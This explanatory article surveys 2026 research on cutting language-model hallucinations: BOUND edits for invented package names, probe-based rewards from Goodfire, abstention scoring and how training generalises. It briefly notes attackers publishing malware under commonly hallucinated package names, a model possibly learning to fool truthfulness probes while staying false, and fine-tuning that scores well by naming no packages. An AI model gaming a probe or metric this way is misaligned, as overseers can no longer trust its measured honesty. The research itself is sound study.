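Programmers usually rely on packages of existing code, which they install by name from a public index such as PyPI for Python. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker who notices a name that models often invent can publish malicious code under it.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for packages that work with weather-forecasting tools, the model listed some real ones, including "cffi" and "iris", along with the invented "ecmwfr" and "pyeawr". ROME and MEMIT are a poor fit for this problem because the request has no single subject to edit and no single right answer. The model needs to better distinguish real package names from plausible invented ones.

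Their method, BOUND, has a localisation step and a training step. It starts with prompts for which the model has produced both real and invented names, and calculates

risk = (score of invented names) − λ · (score of real names)

from the model's scores for the next token at the start of its answer. The constant λ sets how much the real names count. BOUND then works out how strongly the risk depends on each weight by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which measures how fast the risk rises as the weight increases. If the weight is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, the product is 0.1, which is roughly how much the risk would change if the weight were zero. The method averages the sizes of these products over each matrix and selects the five matrices with the highest averages. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 candidates, seven in each block.

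In the second step, gradient descent trains a small addition to each of the five matrices. The training objective rewards real names, penalises invented ones, and penalises changes in the model's predictions on related prompts. The additions for one model take up 731 kilobytes on average, and the whole procedure takes less than two minutes.

Liu and colleagues tested BOUND on three models with 6.7 to 8 billion weights. They used only prompts that had led the model to invent a package in more than half of its attempts, so the starting rates are much higher than a typical user would see. Each edit used 50 of these prompts, leaving 409 to 934 for testing. The table shows the share of package names that were invented, averaged over the three models.

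| Task | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65% |
| Writing installation commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 13% |

The edit carried over to new prompts, but much of the benefit disappeared when the task changed. Invented names probably do the most harm in installation commands and code, which a person or an AI agent may run without checking.

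The side effects were small. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by about 1.4 percentage points in two models and rose by 0.6 in the third. After the edit, the share of recommendations on new prompts that included at least one real package rose from 80% to 82%, although in Qwen3 it fell from 80% to 74%. "Real" means only that the package exists, so a model that recommended the same few famous packages for every request would score very well even though its advice was useless.

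A low hallucination rate can be misleading, as other methods that Liu and colleagues tried show. After full fine-tuning on the same examples, Llama invented no packages in its installation commands because it named no packages at all. ROME had the same result. MEMIT left the models working but hardly reduced the number of invented names.

Localisation helped BOUND, but most of the drop in hallucination came from the training itself. In the unedited models, 44% of the recommended package names were invented. Training randomly chosen matrices cut this to about 22%, and training the same number of selected matrices cut it to 15%. The last two figures come from a sample of 100 prompts per model. Training the selected matrices also did less damage, since 82% of answers included a real package, compared with 73% for the random matrices.

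The training objective mattered more. Without the reward for real names, only 15% of answers contained a real package. With either the penalty for invented names or the penalty for changing other predictions removed, about 56% of the names were invented, more than in the unedited models.

### Using internal signals as a reward

In BOUND, the model's internals determine where to train. They can also help determine what to train for. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this, developed at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

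The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and training makes those with high rewards more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the result. Checking every claim in a long answer about history or law takes much more work, because another model has to search the web for each one.

Prasad and colleagues did that checking once and then trained probes to reproduce the results. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in the answers and looked them up. One probe uses Gemma's activations to recognise where a claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.

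When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score whether a retraction or correction resolved the error, and their scores form the main part of the reward. The reward also depends on whether the reply is readable and on topic. Prasad and colleagues estimate that these probes cost about 90 times less per reply than the original checking.

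During training, the reward probes read the original model's activations as it processes the new reply. If they instead read the activations of the model being trained, training might produce activations that the probes score as truthful while the text stays false.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, and performance on standard benchmarks held up. But only a small part of this came from the new weights alone. If the original model made 1,000 false claims, the contributions would be roughly as follows:

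- The retrained model makes about 100 fewer false claims without any help.
- Putting the corrections into the answer as the model writes it prevents about 350 more, because the model makes fewer errors after seeing its earlier ones corrected.
- The corrections themselves resolve about 130 of the flagged claims.

That leaves about 420. The full result also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes can choose the best. With the same monitoring and its corrections placed in the text, the original Gemma already reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so more than half of the improvement required no change to the weights. A developer who released only the retrained weights would get a reduction of about 10%.

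### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also train a model to abstain by scoring only its replies. The scoring rule that Kalai's team proposed for tests would work as a reward. It gives one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and minus three for a false answer.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability p, and its answer would be right with probability q. Its expected reward is

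J = p · (q − 3(1 − q)) = p · (4q − 3)

If q is 0.9, the bracket is 0.6, so answering more often raises the reward. If q is 0.1, the bracket is −2.6, so answering less often raises it. Under ordinary marking, the expected reward is p · q, which always rises with p, so training would encourage guessing.

To see what happens to the weights, suppose p depends on a score z through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the reward is then

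dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(4q − 3)

and gradient descent changes each weight w in proportion to this slope multiplied by dz/dw, the effect of that weight on z. Whether the weight was to blame for the error doesn't come into it.

For example, let z = a − b, where the weight a pushes the model to answer and the weight b pushes it to abstain. Suppose the model guesses too much only because a is too high. After a false answer, training lowers a and raises b by equal amounts. With enough steps the model stops guessing, but the changes don't show that a was the problem. The same thing happens across billions of weights in a real model, so training can reduce hallucination without revealing which of the old weights were responsible.

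The calculation also shows that the training can't do much unless the model has some internal signal of knowledge, such as the familiarity of a name. Suppose half the questions have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1, and the model's z is the same for all of them. The average of 0.6 and −2.6 is −1, so training pushes the model to abstain on everything. To do better, the model needs a higher z for questions it can answer. Training can achieve this by strengthening a connection between z and the signal, even if nobody has located the signal.

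Ordinary chat training already seems to do something like this, judging by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which abstains by default in chat. But the leading models still give many false answers on SimpleQA.

### How far training carries over

Training changes behaviour most reliably in situations like those in the training data. BOUND reduced hallucinations by 65% when the model recommended packages but by only 13% when it wrote code, although both tasks require telling real package names from invented ones.

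Developers have the same difficulty with much larger training efforts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to give a model good values and conduct, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude often change its behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts. A model's conduct includes being honest about what it doesn't know, so a model could plausibly learn to abstain on trivia questions and still invent a reference in a legal brief. However, Lindsey's observation is about alignment training in general and doesn't measure hallucination.

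According to the update, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey lists generalisation as one of the team's subjects for basic research.

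A fairly simple experiment could test whether reducing one kind of hallucination also reduces others. Researchers could train a model not to invent package names, for example, and then count the citations, biographies and court cases it invents, along with the correct answers it no longer gives. Liu and colleagues tested their edited models only on packages and general programming, so nobody knows whether those models also hallucinate less about anything else.
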